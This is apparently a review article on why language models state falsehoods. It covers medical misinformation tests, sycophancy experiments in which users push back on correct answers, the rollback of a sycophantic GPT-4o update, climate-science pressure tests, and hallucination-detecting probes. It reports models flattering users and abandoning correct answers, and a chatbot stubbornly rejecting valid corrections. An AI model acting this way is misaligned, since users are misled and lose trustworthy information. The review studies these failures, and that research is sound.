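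HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes three sources of the false claims: conversations from public forums and social media, real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation, and 300 simulated cases that physicians had validated. In one discharge note, for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, the false recommendation was to "drink cold milk".

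The researchers asked the models to find the errors. The University of Nebraska Medical Center describes two tasks, detecting misinformation in a recommendation and identifying a logical fallacy. In everyday use, a doctor is more likely to ask for a summary of the note or a letter to the patient, without hinting that the note may contain errors. Models could well pass on more false advice then, but the researchers did not test this.

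Even when told to look for errors, the models accepted 31.7% of the false claims when the wording was neutral. They accepted nearly half of those in the hospital notes and about 9% of those from social media. The researchers also presented each claim in ten other versions, each defending it with a different logical fallacy. The table compares three of these with the neutral wording.

| How the prompt presented the false claim | Share accepted |
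|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 31.7% |
| Appeal to authority (an expert endorses it) | 34.6% |
| Slippery slope (ignoring it will lead to disaster) | 33.9% |
| Appeal to popularity (everyone believes it) | 11.9% |

Only the appeal to authority and the slippery slope made the models more likely to accept a claim. The other eight fallacies lowered acceptance or made no difference. This may be because phrases like "everyone knows" are common in online misinformation, so a bad argument may signal that a claim is false. The prompts did not include a user who keeps insisting on a false claim over several turns, which the next section covers.

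*Medical False Statements*, by Dennstädt, sums up the study in the headline that AI models trust doctors more than social media. The direct evidence for this is thin, since an expert's endorsement raised acceptance by only 2.9 percentage points. The gap between hospital notes and social media is far larger, but the two sets contained different claims. Many health myths on social media are well known, and the training text probably includes pages that refute them. A recommendation that a researcher has just added to a discharge note is new, and accurate details surround it. To isolate the effect of a clinical tone, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both kinds of text.

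Another weakness is that every prompt contained misinformation. A model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on resisting false claims, but it would be useless to a doctor. This concern is realistic because Thelwall found that models asked about methodological errors reported them in most of the published articles he gave them. A fuller test would include unaltered notes and count how often a model objected to correct advice.

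The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT models accepted the fewest false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, accepted 63.6%. Larger models tended to do better, but there were enough exceptions to suggest that training matters too. Size plausibly helps here because a model that has learned more medicine has more information that contradicts a false note. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models were no better protected, perhaps because general knowledge doesn't contradict a meaningless trigger phrase.

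All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier (Gemma 3 came out in March 2025), so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The differences between kinds of text may hold for longer than the rates, but confirming that would require repeating the test.

In *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study, co-author Girish Nadkarni calls for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. Alber and colleagues' knowledge graph is one example. It examines only the finished answer, so it could flag the same false claim whether it came from the model's training data, a blog or a patient's notes.

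## Experiments that press models to change correct answers

A user can also lead a model to state a falsehood by objecting to a correct answer. To measure this effect, researchers ask a model a question and disagree with it when it answers correctly. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors that follow, because the model has just given the right answer. Researchers usually attribute these errors to sycophancy, but they disagree about which part of training produces it.

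### How training can reward agreement

Early evidence came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question. The largest models mostly chose the answer that fitted the user's views. Sharma and colleagues tested factual questions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly said it had made a mistake on 98% of the questions.

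Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the comparisons that developers collect from human raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises their finding that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically why even a slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can have a large effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and gives each answer a score, called a reward. Under the usual assumption, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If raters choose an agreeable answer over an honest one 60% of the time, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

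Training then moves the language model towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. Call the strength of that penalty β. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all others earn another, the best trade-off is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(gap/β)

Suppose the model went along with a false belief 30% of the time before this training, and raters favored agreement by only 60 to 40. After training, the model would go along with it about 76% of the time with a β of 0.2, and 96% of the time with a β of 0.1.

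Shapira and colleagues show more generally that training initially increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers receive higher rewards, on average, than its other answers. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example, that penalty would be 0.41, and the model would still agree 30% of the time.

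On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. This is the developer's own diagnosis of a release that changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the reward.

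### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether human ratings are the main cause. They tested three families of small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. In one test, the models answered 1,000 mathematical and medical questions. GPT-5.5 wrote objections of increasing strength: simple disagreement, a claim to authority, an argument and a citation. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

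| Model | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the models better at holding to correct answers under pressure and the third slightly worse. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models echoed users' opinions and whether they flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, sycophancy generally rose most when the models learned from example answers. OLMo's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final stage, which followed preference training and used automatic rewards.

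The first column is the least reliable, because a model fresh from pretraining often rambles or generates new questions instead of replying. Human ratings could also still be responsible. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have copied a habit that raters originally rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that, by a measure of the models' internal activity, the answers marked as preferred looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three families. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Preference training can make a model sycophantic, but a developer who corrected only the ratings would probably leave much of the problem in place.

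### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Nature*, give experimental evidence that training a model on example answers can make it more sycophantic. They took about 1,600 real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama.

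The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, and was slightly larger still when the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief.

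Any extra training can damage a model, so the warm models' extra errors could have come from the training itself rather than the warm tone. But the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a small loss in the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models in the same way on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold tone. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm tone is therefore the most likely cause of the extra errors.

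The reason tone affects accuracy is less clear. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the two habits together. GPT-4o may instead have softened some of the content when it rewrote the replies, despite its instructions. The experiment does not prove that a warm model has to be inaccurate, because the warm examples did not teach the models to correct a user kindly. A developer who changes only a chatbot's personality should still retest its accuracy, using messages that contain feelings and false beliefs, because the standard tests of knowledge did not detect the problem.

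### When an objection should change an answer

A model can be justified in changing its answer when someone objects. People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so an objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. The greater this difference, the more the model's confidence should fall, and Bayes' rule gives the amount.

Suppose a model is 95% confident, so the odds that its answer is right are 19 to 1. Suppose also that users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which makes an objection three times likelier if the answer is wrong. The model should divide its odds by three:

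19 ÷ 3 = 6.33, or a confidence of 6.33/7.33 = 86%

The model should keep its answer and perhaps check it. If it had been only 60% confident, the odds that it was right would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and its confidence to 33%, so it should drop the answer.

| Confidence before | After one objection | After three independent objections |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 95% | 86% | 41% |
| 75% | 50% | 10% |
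| 60% | 33% | 5% |

The last column applies to three people who each object without having heard the others. One user who makes the same objection three times provides hardly more evidence than one who makes it once. A model that treated each repetition as new evidence would, by the third objection, abandon an answer it had been 95% confident in.

The factor of three is also too high for some subjects. A user who firmly believes that vaccines cause autism will object to the correct answer every time, so the objection is almost no evidence about vaccines. The factor is close to one, and the model's confidence should barely change. If a user instead gives a specific reason, such as a mistake in adding two numbers, the model can redo the sum, and the result matters far more than who objected.

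Actual models depart from this standard. Yang and colleagues cite *BASIL*, a 2026 study in which Atwell and colleagues used a Bayesian framework to argue that rational updating alone does not explain sycophancy.

### The UNESCO and University College London report

The largest test on climate science is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. It covers up to 33 models. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that it uses nine climate and environmental datasets, and Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that the researchers made two of them for the study.

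Without any pressure, the best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions on established facts, depending on the test. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. The models did worse at deciding whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, with even the strongest scoring only 71% to 77%.

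The researchers also wrote 656 questions about climate policy and took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulator that estimates how policies affect emissions and warming. According to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), the best models correctly answered up to 94.5% of questions about a single policy, such as how a coal tax would affect global temperature by 2100. The models averaged 33.8% on questions about whether the combined effect of two policies would be greater than, less than or equal to the sum of their separate effects, where guessing would score 33.3%.

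These two scores are not directly comparable, because one belongs to the best models and the other is an average. An average close to chance does not prove that the models were guessing. If the three answers were equally common, a model that always replied "the same" would also score 33.3%, and its developer would need to correct a specific misconception. "Correct" here means in agreement with En-ROADS, a simulator that necessarily simplifies the world. Still, policies often overlap, so someone who added up a model's estimates for separate policies could greatly overestimate their combined effect. A carbon tax, for instance, cuts emissions less in a country that has already closed its coal plants.

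Five of the models answered questions in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News report, gives average scores of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Scores in Spanish, French and Portuguese were close to those in English. The error rate was nearly twice as high in Swahili (21.7%) as in English (11.4%).

In the pressure test, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models in steps, first simply disagreeing, then claiming expertise and finally presenting fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models endorsed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection.

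That last figure covers only the cases in which a model eventually abandoned a correct answer, as EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) explains. Kitson instead describes it as eight out of ten systems changing their responses under mild disagreement. If a model started with 90 right answers out of 100 and lost 33 of them, it would have lost about 26 at the first objection and 7 later, and kept the other 57. Every model gave way on some questions, but a typical correct answer probably survived.

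Changing 26 of 90 correct answers after a remark such as "I don't think that's right" is still a serious failure. The models may have guessed or been unsure of some of those answers, in which case changing them could be reasonable. But that doesn't excuse changing an answer about the role of carbon dioxide, which any of these models could support with a great deal of evidence. Changing an answer in response to a detailed fake study is more forgivable, because a real study could be a good reason to change it and a model without web access can't check whether the study exists.

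UNESCO attributes the result to training that rewards agreement. This is reasonable, but a test of finished models cannot distinguish that cause from the earlier ones that Yang and colleagues found. A useful comparison would be to repeat the question without objecting. *Humanity's First Exam* showed through repeated tries that models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, and those changes should not count as sycophancy.

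### Which kinds of pressure work

The UNESCO test results cannot show that simple disagreement is stronger pressure than fake evidence, because the steps always came in the same order. The answers that were easiest to change changed at the first step, leaving only firmer ones for the later steps. To compare kinds of pressure, researchers have to apply each one separately.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested this kind of pressure on five models that accept images as well as text. In a single turn, the models gave sycophantic answers in 57.9% of cases on average after a user's plain statement, 45.1% after a claim to authority and 39.8% after social pressure. Under repeated pressure, plain statements were still the most effective, at 51.7%, but social pressure overtook claims to authority. Claiming authority therefore seems to add little to a plain statement. Similarly, Omar and colleagues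 found that an expert's endorsement made models only slightly more likely to accept false medical claims.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study of medical conversations in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so once the model had answered. One possible reason is that a model that has already answered compares the source with its answer, whereas one that hasn't may build its answer on the source. A user who pastes in a dubious article and asks for an opinion would then be at more risk than one who asks first and shares the article later.

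Continued pressure has had mixed effects. The same paper cites studies of medical conversations in which many models gave way at the first objections, as in the UNESCO report. In a study of general conversations, pressure that adapted to the model's replies kept producing more failures over many turns. A test that stops after one objection could therefore miss many of the failures.

### Illogical requests about drugs

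A user can get a model to make a false statement without arguing for it, by requesting a text that assumes it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested this with 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. In a typical request, they told the model that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, so the note would tell people to switch to the same drug.

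The researchers first confirmed that the models could match the two kinds of name. Even so, the three GPT models tested complied with every request, and the most resistant model, a version of Llama, complied with 42%. As in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the models did not use information they had learned. Here the request itself encouraged this, because a model trained to be helpful writes the note that the user wants.

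Telling the models that they could refuse an illogical request helped, as did telling them to recall the relevant medical facts before responding. With both instructions, the strongest GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. These instructions are easy to add, but a user who believes the false claim will not think to add them, so the company running the chatbot would have to.

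Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model on examples of illogical drug requests paired with proper refusals. In a new test, the tuned models rejected 99% to 100% of the illogical requests. They also became better at refusing requests of the same form about other subjects, such as singers who perform under two names, so they had learned something broader than a list of drug names. Their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

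Exam questions are a weak check for excessive refusal because they don't involve passing on a warning. The researchers also tried 20 reasonable requests, some based on real drug recalls, and the tuned models complied with most. Twenty requests are too few to give a precise rate, and a chatbot that refused even one in ten requests for genuine safety warnings would cause problems too. The study also didn't test how the models respond when users argue with a refusal, so the remedy may not work under the pressure used in the UNESCO test.

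### Refusing a valid correction

Training a model to stand firm can go too far. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that the year was still 2022 and that a film already in cinemas had not come out. It responded to each correction by accusing him of being wrong or rude. Language models are especially prone to this error when events are more recent than their training text. A model trained before the 2026 review of magnesium trials could reject a user's accurate description of it, when it would do better to search for the review.

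Tests need to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous and colleagues, calls the first kind "regressive" and the second "progressive". Yang and colleagues used its method for their factual test. In the original study of three commercial models, 14.7% of cases were regressive and 43.5% were progressive. A model that gave way to every objection would also make many progressive changes, so the higher progressive rate is not enough to show good judgement. To show that, a model has to accept valid corrections more readily than false ones.

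Both failures can occur in the same model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between two answers, then gave them advice from another model and told them that model's stated accuracy. When the models could see their own first answer, they became more confident in it and less willing to change. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, and more than Bayes' rule would justify. Training such a model simply to be more stubborn might reduce the second bias and worsen the first.

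The choice also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. For example, a stubborn model might keep 95% of its right answers under pressure but accept only 20% of valid corrections, while a flexible one might keep 80% and accept 90%. In this example, each model gives 100 answers, and a user objects to all of them and supplies the right answer whenever the model is wrong.

| Right answers before the objections | Stubborn model afterwards | Flexible model afterwards |
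|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.5 | 81 |
| 50 | 57.5 | 85 |

The stubborn model does better on textbook climate science, where the first answer is usually right, but the flexible one does far better on a subject where the first answer is often wrong. A pressure test that challenges only correct answers would score the stubborn model higher in both cases, and would give a perfect score to a model that never changed an answer.

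## Studies of what happens inside a model when it makes something up

If a model had a usable signal of which answers were guesses, it could keep its right answers under pressure and drop its wrong ones. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the calculations that produce the text. For each word-piece, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers.

Researchers study activations mainly through probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples to predict, for instance, whether an answer is wrong. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the model runs to test whether those activations affect the output.

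### Familiar names and invented answers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features led to an answer, then tested those hypotheses on the original model.

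When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features active in almost any conversation with a user switch that group on, so declining appears to be the model's default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

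To test causation, the researchers asked about Batkin again and artificially activated the known-name features. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The pathway can fail when the name is familiar but the answer is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined without any intervention.

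This may help to explain invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain. A researcher's name can appear in the training data often enough to switch off the model's default refusal, even if the model has not reliably stored which papers that person wrote. But the Karpathy case is a single example, and nobody has counted how many invented references arise this way. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

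### A model that answers by default

Other models can have the opposite default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It got 402 wrong and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Kazei found no feature that marked the wrong answers, which looked like ordinary attempts with the fact missing. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei plausibly attributes the difference to post-training, but the study did not vary the training.

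Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal just before the first word of its reply. On 30 questions that the model had previously got wrong, 97% of its replies now began with the wording of a refusal, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% ended as refusals, because the model usually went on to give an answer. On a set of questions that it had previously got right, the same push left only 57% of its answers correct. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of the correct answers intact. The signal seems to control how a reply opens and to have little to do with whether the model has the fact.

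### Flagging inventions as the model writes

A more practical approach is to warn the reader without changing the model's behaviour. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each of these details as supported or not. The probes learned to predict the labels from activations near the model's last layer. Running them adds almost no computation, whereas checking every claim with a search engine is slow and expensive.

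A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is an AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The adapted probe also makes small changes to the model. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among several answers to the same question.

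| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes transferred well to medicine and mathematics, even though their training data included no questions from the tests in either subject. The mathematics result is surprising because a solution can be wrong without containing an invented name or date.

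An AUC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. The adapted probe caught 72% of the invented details in long factual answers when its threshold was set to flag 10% of the real ones. At those rates, if a long report contained 200 names, dates and citations, 10 of them invented, the probe would catch about 7 and also flag 19 real ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make models abstain on SimpleQA, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for general use.

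The method is also poorly suited to overstatements such as "magnesium is a proven remedy for insomnia", which contain no invented name, date or citation.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, and one version needs no access to a model's activations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times and grouped answers that meant the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, the discrete version of semantic entropy is

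H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the groups. In the researchers' example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. If six of ten answers were KRAS G12C and four were KRAS G12D, the entropy would be −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if they all matched. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA is a cruder form of the same idea.

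Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a probe. Obeso and colleagues found the reverse, but they trained on about 25,000 labelled responses and concentrated on long answers, which are harder to compare. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, their simple probe barely beat semantic entropy, 0.92 to 0.91. Someone with no labelled data, or no access to the model's activations, would still have reason to use semantic entropy.

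The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it can't detect a wrong answer that a model gives every time. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, a 2025 paper, describes a model that was asked for a third divided by a half. The model took "a third" to mean 3 and answered 6, when the right answer is two-thirds. Its sampled responses followed the same reasoning, so the semantic entropy was 0, as it would be if the model were consistently right.

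Such errors are common enough to matter, though estimates depend on what researchers count. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of a Llama model's hallucinations on one set of questions were identical in all ten runs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looks only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples was almost useless for finding errors among these answers, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.52 for two models. Models are likely to repeat answers they give such high probability, so these figures do not describe errors in general.

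Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to detect consistent errors. This limitation may become more serious as models improve, if GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated errors on *Humanity's First Exam* are typical.

### The geometry of right and wrong answers

A model's repeated answers to a question can also vary more or less widely in meaning. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters about the 2020 and 2022 editions of 100 recurring events. Each model answered every question 150 times, and a separate program turned each answer into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where answers with similar meanings lie close together. The study therefore examines the models' text, not their internal activity.

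Correct answers tended to lie closer together than hallucinated ones, but the two kinds overlapped heavily. The average distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the average distance between two answers of the same kind. When the researchers used labelled answers to find the direction that best separated the two kinds, and measured distance along it, the ratio rose to 7.26. With labels for 30 to 50 answers to a question, they could classify most of the rest. With larger labelled sets, the average F1 score was about 91%.

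This is useful for labelling large research datasets cheaply, but less so for warning a reader, because anyone who has checked 30 answers to a question already has the correct one. Ricco and colleagues also conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures of retrieval, since the models gave both right and wrong answers to the same questions. But the researchers kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, which excluded missing knowledge and most consistent errors.

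### Truth, familiarity or style

A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may instead learn to detect something that often accompanies errors, such as an obscure subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided wrong answers by whether they depended on the subject's name. To test this, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The name probably contributes little if a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", but a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is using a real and strong association between him and the city, where he lived and worked.

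For Llama 3 8B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.93 on errors of the first kind and 0.69 on errors like the one about Obama. Inside the model, the latter looked much like correct recall. They made up 14% of answers about well-known subjects, compared with 1% for the most obscure. Probes may therefore be weakest on the subjects people ask about most.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that this affects leading commercial models, whose activations outside researchers generally cannot read. When Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists, the models had both underlying facts wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors, so a detector of complete ignorance would have found few of them.

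Probes may also be detecting style. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an AUC of 0.95 for a simple probe on right and wrong answers from existing datasets. They argue that length cannot explain this result, since length alone scored at most 0.61. They also report that pushing activations along the direction they found changed how truthfully a model answered. But the directions for different datasets were almost unrelated. When they applied a direction learned from prewritten answers to text the model had generated itself, the AUC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, so that direction does not measure truth in general. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters, and they say the pattern is untested in models with more than 400 billion.

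In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. New probes trained on the altered statements still became less accurate as the statements grew less like the text language models are ordinarily trained on, so a mismatch between the probes' training and test wording cannot explain the drop. Some alterations may have made the statements harder to understand, but a few spelling mistakes should not disrupt a robust internal record of what is true.

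Features of the question can also predict whether a model will answer correctly. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that used only these features, such as the question's words and subject. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether answers were correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was about 25 points on a balanced set of questions, and most of the probe's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome remained on other datasets. The Llama result is better evidence of a real internal signal, at least in one small model. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it answered confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal (the next section covers this kind of training).

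A better test would vary truth and familiarity separately. The table shows how two ideal detectors would respond to statements about magnesium. The last statement is an invented error.

| Statement | Truth detector | Unfamiliarity detector |
|---|---|---|
| High doses can cause diarrhoea (true, familiar) | Passes | Passes |
| It is a proven remedy for insomnia (false, familiar) | Flags | Passes |
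| The 2021 review's 17-minute figure came from 55 people (true, obscure) | Passes | Flags |
| The same figure came from 95 people (false, obscure) | Flags | Flags |

A dataset made up mostly of the first and last kinds cannot distinguish the two detectors, so researchers need to test statements from the middle rows. Cheang and colleagues' result for familiar errors, 0.69, is above chance, so the probe may detect a little more than unfamiliarity. To rule out style, researchers could write each statement in several ways, compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, and repeat the test on sentences that the model wrote itself. They could then intervene on the signal and check whether the model rejects familiar falsehoods more often without also rejecting obscure truths.

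Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked almost as well on text from other models, with AUCs usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, which fits both explanations. Here the probe reads the activations of a second model as that model processes the text, so the probe cannot be detecting uncertainty inside the model that wrote it. It may be detecting errors, or details that are unfamiliar to the second model. The probes did worse on text from larger models, and the researchers suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm what a larger one gets right. This favours the explanation that the probes detect unfamiliar details.

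Even a probe that read a model's knowledge perfectly would miss falsehoods the model had learned as facts. If enough training pages described bixonimania as a real disease, the model's activations might look the same for bixonimania as for conjunctivitis. Finding that error would require checking a source outside the model.

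## Training experiments that try to make models more accurate

During training, developers can compare a model's answers with a reliable source and adjust its parameters to make accurate answers more likely. To test such a method, researchers compare the trained model with the original, or with a copy that was trained differently. Training for something else, such as the warm tone described earlier or the persuasiveness covered in the next section, can also change a model's accuracy.

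### Teaching a model new facts

Early results from fine-tuning models on facts they lacked were discouraging. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts that the model had not learned in pretraining. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it hallucinated more, roughly in proportion to the number learned.

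A common explanation for why fine-tuning on new facts makes models less accurate was that it teaches them to state things they don't know. Later experiments suggest that learning new facts also makes models worse at recalling old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly made it worse at recalling facts about the individuals from its pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly solved the problem.

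*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests why learning new facts can make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not cause such mistakes, even when the researchers added many facts of that kind. At least in this experiment, interference between similar facts is a better explanation than a habit of stating unknown facts, which should have caused mistakes with both kinds of name.

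The same paper offers two remedies. Freezing some of the parameters helps the model retain old facts but stops it from learning new ones, so it suits a developer who only wants to teach a new task. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier predictions as part of the training target, let the model learn the task and the new facts while keeping the old ones.

### Fine-tuning on scientific papers

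Several groups have fine-tuned general models on scientific papers, presumably expecting more accurate answers about science. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, seven of them specialist models that could be compared with the general models they were built on. The researchers chose 500 concepts from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on every concept, then listed references for it.

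The table shows median scores for the general and specialist models. The first two measures check the claims in a paragraph, and the last checks whether the references exist.

| Measure | General models | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|
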